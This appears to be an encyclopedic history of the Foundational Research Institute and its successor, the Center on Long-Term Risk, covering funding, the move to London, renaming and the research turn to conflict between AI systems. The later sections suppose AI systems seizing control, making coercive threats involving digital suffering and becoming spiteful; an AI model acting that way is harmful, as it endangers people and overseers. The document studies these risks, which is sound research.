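The talk seems to have affected how others described FRI within days. A recording appeared on YouTube on 18 June 2017, and FRI published Daniel's notes on 20 June. That same day, someone edited the description of FRI in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum, which shares the wiki, records that the edit removed 6 characters and added 12. This matches a change in the LessWrong history from "future" to "astronomical" in a phrase about risks of suffering. The timing suggests that the editor had seen the talk or the notes, but does not prove it.

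The idea also reached academic writing, mostly through people with some connection to FRI or EAF. In a January 2018 manuscript on the value of the long-term future, Sittler cited Althaus and Gloor alongside Bostrom and thanked Tomasik for comments. The Wikipedia article *Risk of astronomical suffering* recommends a 2021 paper by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who had been on EAF's academic advisory board. It also lists a 2020 BBC feature, a sign of interest outside the movement.

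Philosophers have continued to study the trade-offs. Knutsson's *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025) compares astronomical suffering with extinction, personal disasters and the failure to create anything of positive value. He points out that reducing one of these risks may increase another. Knutsson is affiliated with Stockholm University and the Center for Reducing Suffering, which has published an introduction to s-risks by Baumann.

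### FRI's growing share of the money

FRI was still very small in 2014, when it spent 28,422 US dollars. EAF's predecessors allocated 29,204 Swiss francs to research that year, or 3.7% of the donations in their accounts. That was a little more than FRI spent, since the franc was worth slightly more than the dollar, and it may include money for work that GBS Switzerland did under its own name.

In 2015 the Swiss group spent 72,261 francs on FRI. This was 6.5% of its total spending, which understates FRI's importance to the group because nearly two thirds of the total went to grants to other charities. FRI accounted for about 18% of the 391,271 francs the group spent on its own projects. It was still the smallest of the four main projects by spending, just behind the poker fundraising.

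In 2016 FRI became the largest of EAF's own projects. EAF's board gave it 438,622 of the 877,918 francs that donors had contributed without conditions, and donors earmarked another 52,394 francs for it. Together these sums made up 39% of the donations for these projects.

| Year | Amount for FRI | What the amount measures | Share, leaving out grants to other charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | None | Spending | None |
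| 2014 | 29,204 francs | Donations allocated to research | 10% |
| 2015 | 72,261 francs | Spending | 18% |
| 2016 | 491,016 francs | Donations received | 39% |

The 2015 amount is money FRI spent, while the 2016 amount is money it received, some of which it could save for later. The almost sevenfold increase between them therefore does not show that FRI's work grew that much in a year. The accounts also leave out unpaid work, which was all of FRI's work in 2013, so they understate its early activity.

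The board had to divide the unrestricted donations among four projects, and in one year FRI went from the smallest of the four to the largest. This change in rank is better evidence of FRI's rising priority than the change in the amounts, although factors other than the board's priorities also influenced the split.

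## How did a project of a Basel foundation become a London charity?

Between 2017 and the end of 2021, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) gave up or scaled back most of its projects other than the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). It also moved to London, renamed FRI and then handed its work to a new English charity.

In the same period, donors lost some influence over how money was divided between projects. Late in 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation told supporters that they could no longer earmark gifts for projects such as Raising for Effective Giving (REG) or FRI, although it might make exceptions for large donations. FRI also stopped having separate accounts, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lists FRI's finances from 2018 onwards as part of "EAF core".

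### Giving up the other work

Under its plans for 2019, EAF would hand most of its community building in the German-speaking countries to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement worldwide; the Local Effective Altruism Network (LEAN), which helped local groups; and the groups themselves. EAF had published a guide to running such groups that year and had hosted a retreat for them. It now wanted to concentrate on its core priorities, above all reducing the worst s-risks from advanced AI.

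EAF later said the hand-off took place in 2018, but it was still under way when EAF wrote these plans near the end of that year. Organisers in Germany said EAF's support ended at the beginning of 2019.

LEAN soon announced, in *Local Effective Altruism Network's new focus for 2019*, that it would stop supporting groups directly. It had helped to start more than 100 groups since 2015 and gave organisers websites, mailboxes and day-to-day advice. To avoid duplicating efforts, it passed this work to CEA, which was spending more on it. This left CEA as the only professional organisation among EAF's chosen successors.

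In *Announcing plans for a German Effective Altruism Network focused on Community Building* (2019), Alexander Herwix, who helped to run the Cologne group, and six other German organisers argued that CEA could not fill the gap from abroad. The Netherlands, France and Norway each had a national organisation to support local groups, and Germany had none. CEA could offer grants, but many practical problems required local knowledge. For example, CEA usually had to send money to an organiser's personal bank account, which worked for occasional refunds but was cumbersome for larger sums and made a group's finances depend on one person.

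The seven organisers were looking for money to start their own network, so they had a reason to emphasise the gap. But EAF partly agreed with them. *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020*, published at the end of 2019, says EAF realised in August that it could have done more to ensure a smooth transition for national coordination in Germany. EAF put some extra resources into this in the second half of the year.

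The organisers founded their network, NEAD, on 5 October 2019 at a retreat in Cologne, after the German groups had spent most of a year without a national organisation. They wrote in *Announcing the launch of the German Effective Altruism Network* that it filled the gap EAF had left. NEAD had a volunteer board and was still looking for money to become more professional. From 2020 to 2022, CEA paid one person to build the community across Germany, independently of NEAD. The association is now called EA Germany, and in *EA Germany's Strategy for 2023* it counted about 50 volunteer organisers in 25 local and university groups.

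CLR's website has its own version of the 2020 plans, *Our plans for 2020*, which replaces EAF's name with CLR's in many places. It omits the poker fundraising, the tax service for donors, the Zurich ballot initiative and the mistake over the German groups. CLR probably removed whatever concerned the wider foundation rather than its own research, but people who read only this version will not learn that EAF regretted how it had handled the transfer.

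EAF kept two other large activities going, but with little ambition for them. In 2018 REG raised about $5.2 million that its donors would not otherwise have given to effective charities, mostly because of work done in earlier years. EAF estimated that this was worth $4.9 million after costs, more than five times its entire 2019 budget. It still decided not to expand REG, because raising money for others did not directly serve its main priorities and the project was hard to enlarge.

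The tax service had a weaker record. It passed on about $2.5 million in 2018, but EAF thought donors would have given all but $400,000 of that without the service. EAF estimated the net benefit at $57,851 after subtracting expenses and the value of what staff could have done instead, though this ignored any benefit from drawing donors into the movement. EAF began looking for someone to take over the service.

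### From Berlin to London

EAF had its legal seat in Basel, but most accounts place its working headquarters in Berlin before the move. Its *ANBI Information*, a notice about its Dutch charitable status, lists both cities as its location. EAF also had a charitable association in Berlin, where it moved in with the Benckiser Stiftung Zukunft, a major German foundation, in 2018. In its plans for 2020, EAF wrote that it had relocated its headquarters "from Berlin to London".

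EAF moved in 2019, taking offices for a team of six in Primrose Hill, a district in north London. Some of its researchers worked remotely, and it hoped they would join the office in 2020. It held its 2019 research workshops in Berlin in March, the San Francisco Bay Area in May and near London in November.

EAF expected London to make it easier to attract and keep staff, and to work with researchers and effective altruism organisations there and in Oxford. It did not name the researchers, but people from the London AI company DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had attended its workshop in May.

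The move also reversed part of an earlier plan. At the end of 2018, EAF wrote that universities, AI companies and other effective altruism organisations often gave researchers an excellent environment, which it "currently cannot provide". It therefore planned to act as a global network, keeping researchers in touch wherever they worked. During 2019, Stefan Torges, its co-executive director, wrote a report on what makes research teams produce unusually original work. EAF concluded from the report that it should address its lack of research leadership and that its researchers should work physically closer together.

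A shared office in London would help with the second problem. For the first, EAF turned to Jesse Clifton, the main author of its new research agenda on conflict between AI systems. He was still working on a doctorate in statistics in North Carolina when EAF hired him part-time. At the end of 2019, EAF hoped he would become lead researcher in mid-2020, but by March it was already calling him its research director.

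London was expensive. EAF had budgeted $925,000 for the equivalent of 12 full-time staff in 2019. For 2020 it budgeted $994,000 for 7.4, which raised the cost per position from about $77,000 to about $134,000. It attributed the increase to the cost of living and the loss of free office space. The comparison may overstate the effect of the move, since some costs, such as workshops, do not fall in proportion to staff numbers.

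A team of six moved into Primrose Hill in London, and the Charity Commission records 17 employees for 2024. This growth is consistent with EAF's hope of attracting more staff, but nobody can tell how many people it would have hired in Berlin.

### What EAF regretted about the change

Some people in EAF's network opposed the move to London and thought the foundation had not considered it carefully. EAF maintained that it had, but admitted it had sometimes explained the decision carelessly. It then gave people more background on its reasoning.

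At the end of 2018 EAF wrote that it also regretted changing its strategy too slowly and planning too little. Its fundraising suited established charities, but by then it thought the best opportunities were individual scholars, research groups and little-known organisations, which were harder to fund this way. As a result, it had not used its employees' time well. It had also been slow to hire enough operations staff, which put too much pressure on those it had.

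A year later, EAF regretted not having foreseen how concentrating on s-risk research would change the daily tasks and responsibilities of everyone who worked there. It thought it could have prepared them better.

In the same document, EAF said it had still been "substantially uncertain" about its strategic goals at the end of 2018. The plans it had published at that time gave little sign of this. In them, EAF described research on s-risks as its core priority and called a donation to EAF the "best bet" for people who wanted to reduce suffering in the long-term future.

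The managers who took over EAF at the end of 2016 noticed that it planned poorly. Three years later, it still had no reliable routine for making its annual plans. EAF blamed repeated reorganisation and promised to make planning a priority in 2020.

Hiring also went badly in 2019. EAF offered two people jobs, one researching possible grants and the other working on operations. One candidate declined, and the other appointment failed within a few months. EAF concluded that it should have hired more slowly and first worked out what the jobs involved.

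These are the organisation's own judgements, and it chose which failures to publish. Its accounts of the move and the German groups are still useful, because in both it conceded something to its critics.

### Choosing a new name

EAF had expected to announce its new name in January 2020 but did so on 6 March. FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), and EAF stopped using its own name as a brand. Jonas Vollmer wrote the announcement, according to a bibliographic entry for CLR.

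In the announcement, EAF presented the new name as part of a larger change of strategy. It now wanted to build a community of researchers working on s-risks, and the move to London, Clifton's appointment and the research agenda all served that aim. EAF also had specific complaints about both old names.

FRI's name seemed confusing and grandiose for what the group did, and outsiders had told EAF so unprompted. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, "institute" is also a protected term in the UK, and it did not suit such a small research group. The word suggested an organisation that mainly published academic papers, whereas the staff also made grants, held workshops and advised people on their careers. Some of their research was in areas where academic papers are less common, such as macrostrategy, the study of which large-scale developments matter most for the long-term future and how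 to improve them.

EAF's name was out of date. The founders had chosen it for an organisation that would coordinate effective altruists in the German-speaking countries, which EAF no longer did. People also confused the Effective Altruism Foundation with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and were likely to do so more often in Britain. EAF decided to keep the name for its legal entities, only to save work. Besides the Swiss foundation and the Berlin association, EAF listed an entity that filed Form 990, the annual return of American tax-exempt organisations, for 2020 to 2022.

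The staff first listed what they wanted from a new name. It had to be descriptive but flexible enough to survive future changes in their work, short, easy to pronounce, respectable in academic circles, unique, and memorable. They collected more than 600 ideas together with people from the wider community and narrowed them down in several rounds. The winning name came from a brainstorming session among the core team.

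The team discussed whether the name should mention suffering and decided to put the word in the tagline and mission statement instead. They believed, based on feedback and their own experience, that academics and other people outside effective altruism tended to associate "suffering" with direct charity or with activism on present-day causes. They thought "risk" would still convey, "to some degree", that the organisation wanted to prevent bad outcomes.

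Tomasik had made the opposite choice in 2008, when he put "Reducing Suffering" in the title of his website to widen its appeal. He wanted to interest general readers in essays on ethics, while CLR hoped to recruit researchers and work with academics. They may both have been right about their own audiences, but neither offered more than personal impressions as evidence.

The neutral name also does not show how CLR differs from most other organisations concerned with advanced AI, because "long-term risk" could equally describe work on human extinction or climate change. The staff had wanted a name that was both descriptive and flexible, but the one they chose is more flexible than descriptive.

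Readers who commented on the announcement online mostly liked the new name, but they discussed its pronunciation more than the strategy behind it. One asked whether to spell out the letters or say "clear", and another pointed out that people pronounce ICLR, the name of a machine learning conference, as "eye clear". The team had already found in surveys that few people liked "clear", so it preferred to spell out the letters. The new name avoided confusion with one effective altruism organisation, but "C-L-R" sounds much like CEEALAR, the new abbreviation for another, better known as the EA Hotel.

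One commenter had wondered why the name used "on" and not "for", before realising that a "Center for Long-Term Risk" might seem to be in favour of risk. Another welcomed the change because it could help longtermism develop separately from the rest of effective altruism. A third joked that he regretted losing FRI because he had hoped for an organisation called F-something-I for every letter of the alphabet. Only a handful of people commented, and most clearly knew the movement well, so their approval is weak evidence of how the name sounded to academics or the public, whose reactions had been the reason for leaving out "suffering".

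### A separate charity in England

FRI remained part of EAF after it was renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). The announcement on EAF's website makes this clearer than the version on CLR's, describing CLR as a project that will "carry out most of our activities", where "our" refers to EAF. The staff worked in London under the new name, but the foundation in Basel was still responsible for them.

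The Charity Commission registered a new English charity on 7 July 2021, sixteen months after the announcement. It is a charitable incorporated organisation, a legal form that lets a charity own property and sign contracts in its own name without being a company. It is the "foundation" type, in which the trustees are normally the only members. Like EAF, the new charity therefore had no wider membership that could vote on its direction.

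The Charity Commission's list of former names shows that the new charity once shared EAF's name, which fits the decision in 2020 to keep using that name for legal purposes.

EAF transferred CLR's operations to the new charity at the end of 2021. CLR reports the transfer on its transparency page but gives no reason for it. One advantage was that an English charity could employ staff and rent offices where the team already worked. British tax relief may have been another, because the tax authority recognises the charity for Gift Aid, which lets charities reclaim the basic-rate tax British donors have paid on their gifts.

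The register supports CLR's account of the timing. The earliest accounts it lists are for the year that ended on 31 December 2022, the charity's first full year of work. CLR filed those accounts and the next two sets on time, each within a day of the 31 October deadline. The filings give outsiders information about CLR's finances besides its own budgets and fundraising posts.

The charity's legal purposes cover the same mix of work that had made "institute" seem too narrow. They include research, grants to other researchers, conferences and workshops, and coaching and mentoring. Its trustees also provided continuity. The register lists five with their dates of appointment:

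| Trustee | Appointed | Earlier connection with EAF |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas Vollmer | 7 July 2021 | Co-executive director |
| Max Daniel | 13 September 2021 | Represented FRI at a conference in 2017 |
| Tobias Baumann | 1 December 2021 | Wrote for FRI |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 18 January 2022 | Commented on a draft of the 2020 plans |
| Stefan Torges | 3 July 2023 | Co-executive director |

Daniel, Baumann and Torges had also commented on the 2020 plans. CLR was legally independent of EAF, but people who had helped to run or advise EAF oversaw it. The Swiss foundation and EAF's Berlin association both supported the new charity.

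The charity has since left Primrose Hill. An earlier copy of the Charity Commission's *Contact information Center on Long-Term Risk* lists its address as Imperial Works on Perren Street, also in north London, while the current register entry lists an office on Chiswell Street, closer to the centre.

### The end of EAF

After CLR became independent, the Effective Altruism Foundation no longer had a large project of its own. It went into formal liquidation on 16 December 2024. The foundation announced this in one sentence, thanking people for their support and giving no reason.

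Unlike an association, a Swiss foundation cannot vote to dissolve itself. According to the Basel-Stadt commercial register's leaflet *Auflösung, Liquidation und Löschung juristischer Personen* (2024), its supervisory authority has to order the dissolution. For EAF, this is the federal supervisory authority in Bern. According to the same leaflet, a dissolved body continues to exist while a liquidator settles its affairs.

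The records give two different years for EAF's end. Its liquidation began in December 2024, but CLR writes that EAF "ceased operations in 2025". During the liquidation, the foundation has to add "in Liquidation" to its name. EAF's notice names Daniel Kestenholz as liquidator.

The association in Berlin stayed active for little longer than the foundation, if at all. In a separate notice, the Effective Altruism Foundation describes the association as no longer active as of 2025, though it may not have been formally dissolved.

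## How did the research narrow from suffering in general to conflict between AI systems?

FRI's early research ranged from wild animals to the nature of happiness, but by the end of 2019 its researchers were mainly studying conflict between AI systems. The focus first narrowed in 2016, when FRI argued that people who want to reduce future suffering should concentrate on AI. It narrowed again in 2019, when EAF added that, of all the ways AI might lead to suffering, conflict was one of the best to work on.

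### The case for concentrating on AI

Lukas Gloor argued for focusing on AI in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He began by putting the chance that machines surpass human intelligence this century above 15%, even on very conservative assumptions. He cited a survey of the hundred most-cited AI researchers in which the median estimate was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050.

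He then compared AI with other ways of influencing the future. Laws, institutions and social norms change, so the good that people do through them tends to fade. An AI system has a reason to keep its goal, because a successor with a different goal would not work towards the original one. If such a system gained control, its goal might shape the world for millions or billions of years.

The stakes would also be higher. More resources help with almost any goal, so Gloor expected a superintelligent AI to settle space, where it might create far more minds than Earth has ever held. These minds might suffer as workers, or inside simulations of evolution that the AI ran to learn about aliens. An AI that wanted as many minds as possible might not care whether they were happy. Finally, civilisations that had spread through space might go to war. Gloor gave conflict no special weight among these four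 routes.

He expected most future suffering to come from a few rare and extremely bad scenarios, much as a few very large wars account for most war deaths. This idea was important later because it justifies working on an unlikely scenario if the harm would be great enough.

The argument works only if an AI's goals are stable, if computer programs can suffer, and if people today can steer those goals. Gloor defended the possibility of digital suffering at some length, pointing out that several major theories of mind allow for it. He gave less support for the claim that people can influence the goals, citing the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who called for precautions around nuclear bombs well before anyone had built one.

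Magnus Vinding, who also wanted to reduce suffering, replied to Gloor in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He thought most talk of superintelligence confused cognitive abilities with the ability to achieve goals in general. This is a fair challenge to some of Gloor's evidence. A program can beat everyone at Go, but gaining control of the world would take equipment, allies and opportunities as well as cognitive ability. Vinding accepted that AI poses many serious risks, but he wanted more research on what to prioritize before anyone became confident of the answer.

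FRI also saw AI as a possible remedy. In a journal article, Sotala and Gloor (2017) discussed suffering risks that a superintelligent AI might prevent as well as those it might cause. By the end of 2019, the Center on Long-Term Risk still listed Gloor's 2016 essay as background to its strategy but called it "somewhat dated".

### From AI to conflict

At the end of 2018, conflict was still one of several research topics at the Effective Altruism Foundation. For 2019, the foundation planned research on decision theory and bargaining, fail-safe measures and macrostrategy. It particularly wanted to make progress on preventing conflicts involving AI systems and on understanding the different approaches to alignment. It also regretted not having published a research agenda, which it thought would have helped researchers coordinate.

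Conflict became the main subject during 2019. EAF credited that year's three research workshops with improving its priorities and helping it develop an agenda. In the agenda's preface, which the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes in its plans for 2020, the researchers named malevolence, accident and conflict as sources of s-risks. They believed s-risks from conflict were "among the most important, tractable, and neglected".

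The researchers thought conflict between AI systems was important mainly because of threats. Threats between powerful states had already endangered civilisation during the Cold War, and transformative AI might greatly increase the damage a threat could do. They thought threats against altruistic values might be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

The argument that researchers could make progress on the problem is easier to find in CLR's later reviews. Developers who fail to give an AI system the right goals might still make it bargain cooperatively, because this requires only a rough influence on its values. Economists and political scientists had also studied failed bargaining for decades, so researchers had existing work to build on.

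None of this proves that conflict deserves more attention than accidents, such as an AI that carelessly creates workers who suffer. The preface gave no estimates for either. A year later, in its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the Center on Long-Term Risk was still planning to publish a post explaining why it focused on conflict.

The argument also assumes that the future will contain several powerful actors, and that they might fight even when they would all prefer a deal. Jesse Clifton's research agenda is largely about how this could happen.

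### Clifton's research agenda

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) proposed research on preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation between actors with transformative AI. These failures include wars, coercion and long-running social dilemmas, in which each side acts in its own interest and everyone ends up worse off. The actors could be independent AI systems or people using powerful but narrow AI tools.

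Clifton started with a question from the study of war: why do rational opponents fight when they could agree on the likely result and avoid the losses? The political scientist James Fearon gave three answers in 1995. The opponents may be unable to commit to keeping a settlement, they may have private information about their own strength and a reason to exaggerate it, or they may be fighting over something they cannot divide.

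Clifton thought the last answer less plausible because of an argument by another political scientist, Robert Powell. Suppose two countries want an indivisible territory worth 10 units, both believe the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each would lose 2 units by fighting, whoever won. On average, war is worth 6 − 2 = 4 units to the first country and 4 − 2 = 2 to the second. A lottery for the territory with the same odds is worth 6 to the first and 4 to the second. They can therefore avoid fighting, as long as they agree on the odds and both honour the result. This leaves commitment and private information as the main problems.

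Advanced AI systems may be able to make firmer commitments than people can, predict one another more accurately, and modify themselves or build successors. These abilities could make conflict less or more likely, since a system that can prove it will keep a promise may also be able to prove it will carry out a threat.

The agenda has six main parts:

| Part | Typical questions | Fields |
|---|---|---|
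| Strategy and governance | Will one actor or several have the most powerful AI, and which distribution of power is safest? | Public policy, international relations, game theory, AI |
| Credibility | When can AI systems convince each other that they will do what they promise or threaten? | Game theory, behavioural economics, AI |
| Peaceful bargaining | Which ways of bargaining avoid destructive conflict and still appeal to rational agents? | Game theory, international relations, AI |
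| Contemporary AI architectures | How do current training methods affect the way AI systems treat one another? | Machine learning, game theory |
| Humans in the loop | How do people behave when they bargain with AI systems or oversee them? | Machine learning, behavioural economics |
| Foundations of rational agency | How should agents with limited computing power decide, and should they consider more than what their choices cause? | Formal epistemology, decision theory, AI |

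Clifton illustrated the part on credibility with a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz. Tennenholtz let the players in a prisoner's dilemma submit computer programs that could read each other's code. One such program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching programs.

The solution is fragile, since two developers are unlikely to write identical programs. Reading the code may also not be enough. Clifton imagined two robots that act by pressing buttons. Each can read that the other's program will output "cooperate", but the other robot might still not press the matching button.

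### How bargaining fails, and why threats matter

Two systems can reach an outcome that neither wants. Suppose systems A and B have to divide 10 units of some resource. Each can stay open to an equal split or bind itself in advance to demand 6. If only one demands 6, the other accepts the remaining 4. If both demand 6, neither can back down, so they fight. The fight destroys the resource, and each side loses another 2 units.

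| | B stays open | B demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays open | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 4, B gets 6 |
| A demands 6 | A gets 6, B gets 4 | A loses 2, B loses 2 |

A fight leaves both systems worse off than any agreed split, because each loses 2 units, while even a system that gave the other all 10 would lose nothing. But each had a good reason for its demand. If A expects B to stay open, demanding 6 earns it an extra unit. If A expects B to demand 6, it should stay open and take 4. Each therefore has an incentive to commit first and make sure the other knows.

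Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken, after two drivers racing towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver can force the other to swerve by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, but they crash if both do it at once. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had a grant from EAF's fund, called this danger for AI a "commitment race". Clifton noted that transparency could help one system notice the other's commitment in time to avoid a clash, but that a system also has more reason to commit if its rival is watching.

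If neither side can tell what the other will do, each might choose at random. In equilibrium, each demands 6 units with probability 1/7. Both options are then worth about 4.86 units on average, so neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. They will fight one time in 49.

Fights would be rarer if they were more destructive. If each side lost 95 units instead of 2, each would demand 6 only one time in 100, and they would fight one time in 10,000. The average loss from fighting would also fall. So this model doesn't support the fear that conflict becomes more dangerous as the stakes rise, unless the systems misjudge each other.

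In 2020, CLR studied one way that AI systems might misjudge each other. If different companies develop two systems separately, each may learn a way of bargaining that is reasonable but incompatible with the other's. Each might expect the other to yield. They might also start with different beliefs about how strong each side is. CLR thought developers could reduce the risk by coordinating on certain features of their systems.

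Clifton suggested that instead of binding itself to demand 6, each system could make the more careful commitment to fight only if the other rejects a particular split. An equal split gives each 5 units, more than the 4.86 it can expect from choosing at random. However, A and B must agree on what is fair. If A's formula gives A 5.1 units and B's formula gives B 5, they will fight over a tenth of a unit. Clifton recognised this weakness and suggested that systems could commit to a longer bargaining procedure instead of a single offer.

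A fight over 10 units wastes resources but doesn't have to cause suffering. Threats can turn the same kind of failure into an s-risk, because a threatener chooses something its target badly wants to avoid, such as the suffering of digital minds. The amount of suffering then depends on how many minds the threatener can create, and could be far out of proportion to what the two sides are disputing.

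In Clifton's example of a threat, a target that gives in loses 5 units and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. A rational threatener that expects no further dealings with the target would not accept a loss of 2 units to punish a refusal it can no longer change. The target can work this out and refuse safely.

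The threat becomes believable if the threatener has committed to carrying it out or needs to protect its reputation. An AI system might also have picked up human habits, such as rejecting an unfair share of some money even when that means getting nothing, as people often do in experiments. Once the target believes the threat, it loses less by giving in than by refusing. But the target may already have committed to refusing all threats, in the hope of discouraging them. If both sides have made such commitments, the threatener carries out the threat and both lose.

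Clifton included Tobias Baumann's proposal for surrogate goals in the agenda. The proposal would give a potential target of threats an extra goal that it does not really value. A threatener would have an incentive to threaten this goal instead, and nobody would suffer if it carried out the threat.

### Malevolence, ECL and macrostrategy

CLR never worked only on conflict. In its plans for 2020 it listed "very important" subjects that did not fit into Clifton's agenda, such as sadism and hatred, rights for digital minds, the risks of genetic enhancement, and near misses in alignment. It left its researchers free to choose among them and expected to cover only a small part of the list. Its stated research priorities changed almost every year:

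| Year | Main research priorities in CLR's or EAF's plans |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Decision theory and bargaining, fail-safe measures, macrostrategy |
| 2020 | The questions in Clifton's agenda, and other areas |
| 2021 | Cooperation and conflict first, malevolence second |
| 2022 | Cooperative AI, ECL, AI forecasting and other topics |
| 2023 | Preventing AI conflict, testing language models, ECL, macrostrategy |
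| 2024 | Advice for people who oversee AI systems, testing language models |

Malevolence became a priority after David Althaus and Baumann published a post in 2020 on reducing long-term risks from malevolent people. A malevolent agent may value suffering for its own sake, unlike the two sides in the conflicts Clifton described. The Center on Long-Term Risk planned to study how AI systems might come to prefer creating suffering, and how important malevolence was compared with its other work.

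The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) made less progress in 2021 than it had hoped because an important member of staff was ill for most of the year, according to its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. By the end of 2022, malevolence was no longer one of CLR's three main research programmes. CLR continued part of this research in its work on conflict, studying how to keep AI systems from becoming spiteful or wanting conflict for its own sake.

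The three programmes in 2022 were AI conflict, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and s-risk macrostrategy. AI conflict took up most of the research effort. ECL is Caspar Oesterheld's idea about helping distant agents who reason alike. Emery Cooper studied whether it should change which causes people prioritize, and Kokotajlo, who had joined the staff in 2020, studied how likely future agents are to cooperate this way without encouragement.

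The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Priority areas* page lists *The Evidentialist's Wager*, a paper by William MacAskill, Oesterheld and three others, as an example of work in this area. The paper argues that altruists may have reason to follow such theories even if they think them probably wrong. Someone might give such a theory a 1% chance of being right and think that, if it is right, their choice goes together with the choices of 1,000 similar people. If each choice is worth 1 unit, following the theory has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, while ignoring it is worth only 0.99. The conclusion depends heavily on how many people one counts as similar.

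CLR wrote in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* that ECL might require people to promote a weighted sum of the values of agents across the universe, "with little dependence on our own values". CLR would then have reason to prioritise suffering only to the extent that those other agents cared about it. ECL also made cooperation between AI systems more valuable, so it supported CLR's work on conflict but weakened the original reason for that work.

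Kokotajlo left for OpenAI in 2022. CLR judged that its work outside the conflict group had made moderate progress that year, but Kokotajlo and Cooper had many ideas they had not yet written up.

Another researcher, Tristan Cook, worked on macrostrategy and built two models. One estimated the best time to spend money on reducing AI risks, and he and his co-author concluded that people should probably already be spending more. The other estimated how likely a civilisation from Earth is to meet an alien one, which would affect the chance of conflict in the distant future.

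### The Causes of Conflict group

Clifton led CLR's largest research team, the Causes of Conflict Research Group. In 2022 its other members were Anni Leskelä, Anthony DiGiovanni, Julian Stastny, Maxime Riché, Mia Taylor and Nicolas Macé. In 2021 the group developed game-theoretic models of future conflicts, partly to explain its reasoning to other researchers and people at AI companies.

Three of the group's publications took up problems from the agenda. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), by Stastny, Riché, Clifton and three others, is about systems that disagree over which deal is fair, like A and B with their different formulas. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, accepted it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, addresses Fearon's problem of private information by studying agents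 that can commit to revealing what they know on certain conditions. AAAI, another large AI conference, accepted the paper for 2023.

The third was a series of posts by Clifton, DiGiovanni and Samuel Martin (2022), *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* The series examined when artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, which can handle almost any task, would still end up in conflict without special work to prevent it. CLR's whole priority rests on this question, but CLR reported that the series "didn't get much engagement".

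In 2022 the group moved from explaining conflict towards preventing it. It began to evaluate surrogate goals and ways of stopping commitment races. It also began testing how language models reason and behave in situations that call for cooperation.

In his review of 2023, Clifton reported progress in understanding how commitment races lead to conflict and when safe Pareto improvements, which include surrogate goals, could prevent the damage. The researchers also looked for ways to make surrogate goals believable, such as monitoring the computing power that AI systems use. With outside collaborators, they created Welfare Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy better suited to research on cooperation, and tested several language models on it.

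Clifton admitted that the organisation had built up "a lot of research debt", meaning ideas that nobody had yet made usable by others. For 2024 he planned to draft a manual for people who oversee advanced AI systems. It would advise them on using SPIs and on leaving the hardest bargaining decisions to wiser successors. He also planned more systematic tests for spite and similar traits, though he was unsure how much researchers could learn about later systems from current language models. In June 2024 CLR published a separate agenda for measuring such traits, and a note above Clifton's original agenda refers to it.

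### Was conflict the right priority?

Very capable AI systems might avoid conflict without help, which is one reason to doubt the case for this research. They would understand game theory better than people do and would have strong reasons to look for a deal. Clifton was not confident that they would succeed. People might still control how the systems bargain, and people do not always bargain rationally. Training could give the systems human-like habits, and even rational systems might settle on incompatible deals. Developers may also have to prepare some solutions early, because an AI system can prove its intentions to others only if it has been made transparent enough.

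These replies show how conflict could happen, but not how likely it is. CLR's fund supported research on the doubt in 2022, when it gave Martin a six-month extension of a grant to study whether work on AI conflict is redundant with work on alignment.

The priority also loses much of its value if one AI system soon dominates all others. Clifton agreed that a single dominant actor seemed to make conflict less likely, at least once it was in control. But he thought the question was more complicated, because scholars of international relations disagree about which distributions of power are safest. A dominant system might still meet an alien civilisation, as in Cook's model, but that is a much more speculative reason to work on bargaining today.

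In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding criticised people who move too quickly from the idea that AI will dominate the future to the conclusion that the best response is technical safety research for a sudden leap in AI. This criticism applies only partly to CLR. Clifton's agenda covered governance and did not assume a sudden leap, but most of the specific measures CLR had studied by the end of 2022 were technical.

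Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in California, gave CLR a mixed testimonial for its 2022 fundraiser. He was glad that someone was working on fates worse than the destruction of civilisation, and thought CLR had occasionally made small amounts of progress. But he would have endorsed it more strongly if it had spent less effort on what seemed to him "obvious dead-ends". He did not name them, so it is unclear whether he meant the work on conflict.

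### Could the research backfire?

Clifton raised the possibility in the agenda that research on conflict might make conflict worse. Anyone who learns how to make commitments more believable can use that knowledge to make better threats. He also noted the argument that some Cold War strategists did more harm than good by applying idealised models of rationality too naively. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a report on the wider field, also has a section on the potential downsides of such research.

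Clifton responded by making these dangers a subject of research. In 2021 some of CLR's staff began studying methods for making decisions under deep uncertainty, after long discussions about whether trying to improve the distant future might have large unintended effects. This worry is close to the problem of cluelessness.

In its review of that year, the Center on Long-Term Risk conceded that its best ideas for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as doing more research, or "non-robust", and so needed further study before anyone put them into practice. Two years after Clifton's agenda, CLR therefore had no direct measure against s-risks that it was ready to recommend.

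CLR also left much of its research unpublished because it thought that drawing more attention to s-risks could itself be harmful. It acknowledged that this made it hard to give the public a clear review of its progress. In 2021 it had no systematic evaluation of its research, least of all by outside experts, which it called "not ideal". By the end of 2022 it was getting feedback from journals, conferences and outside researchers who read its drafts, but most of the conflict group's research from that year had still not reached the people it was for.

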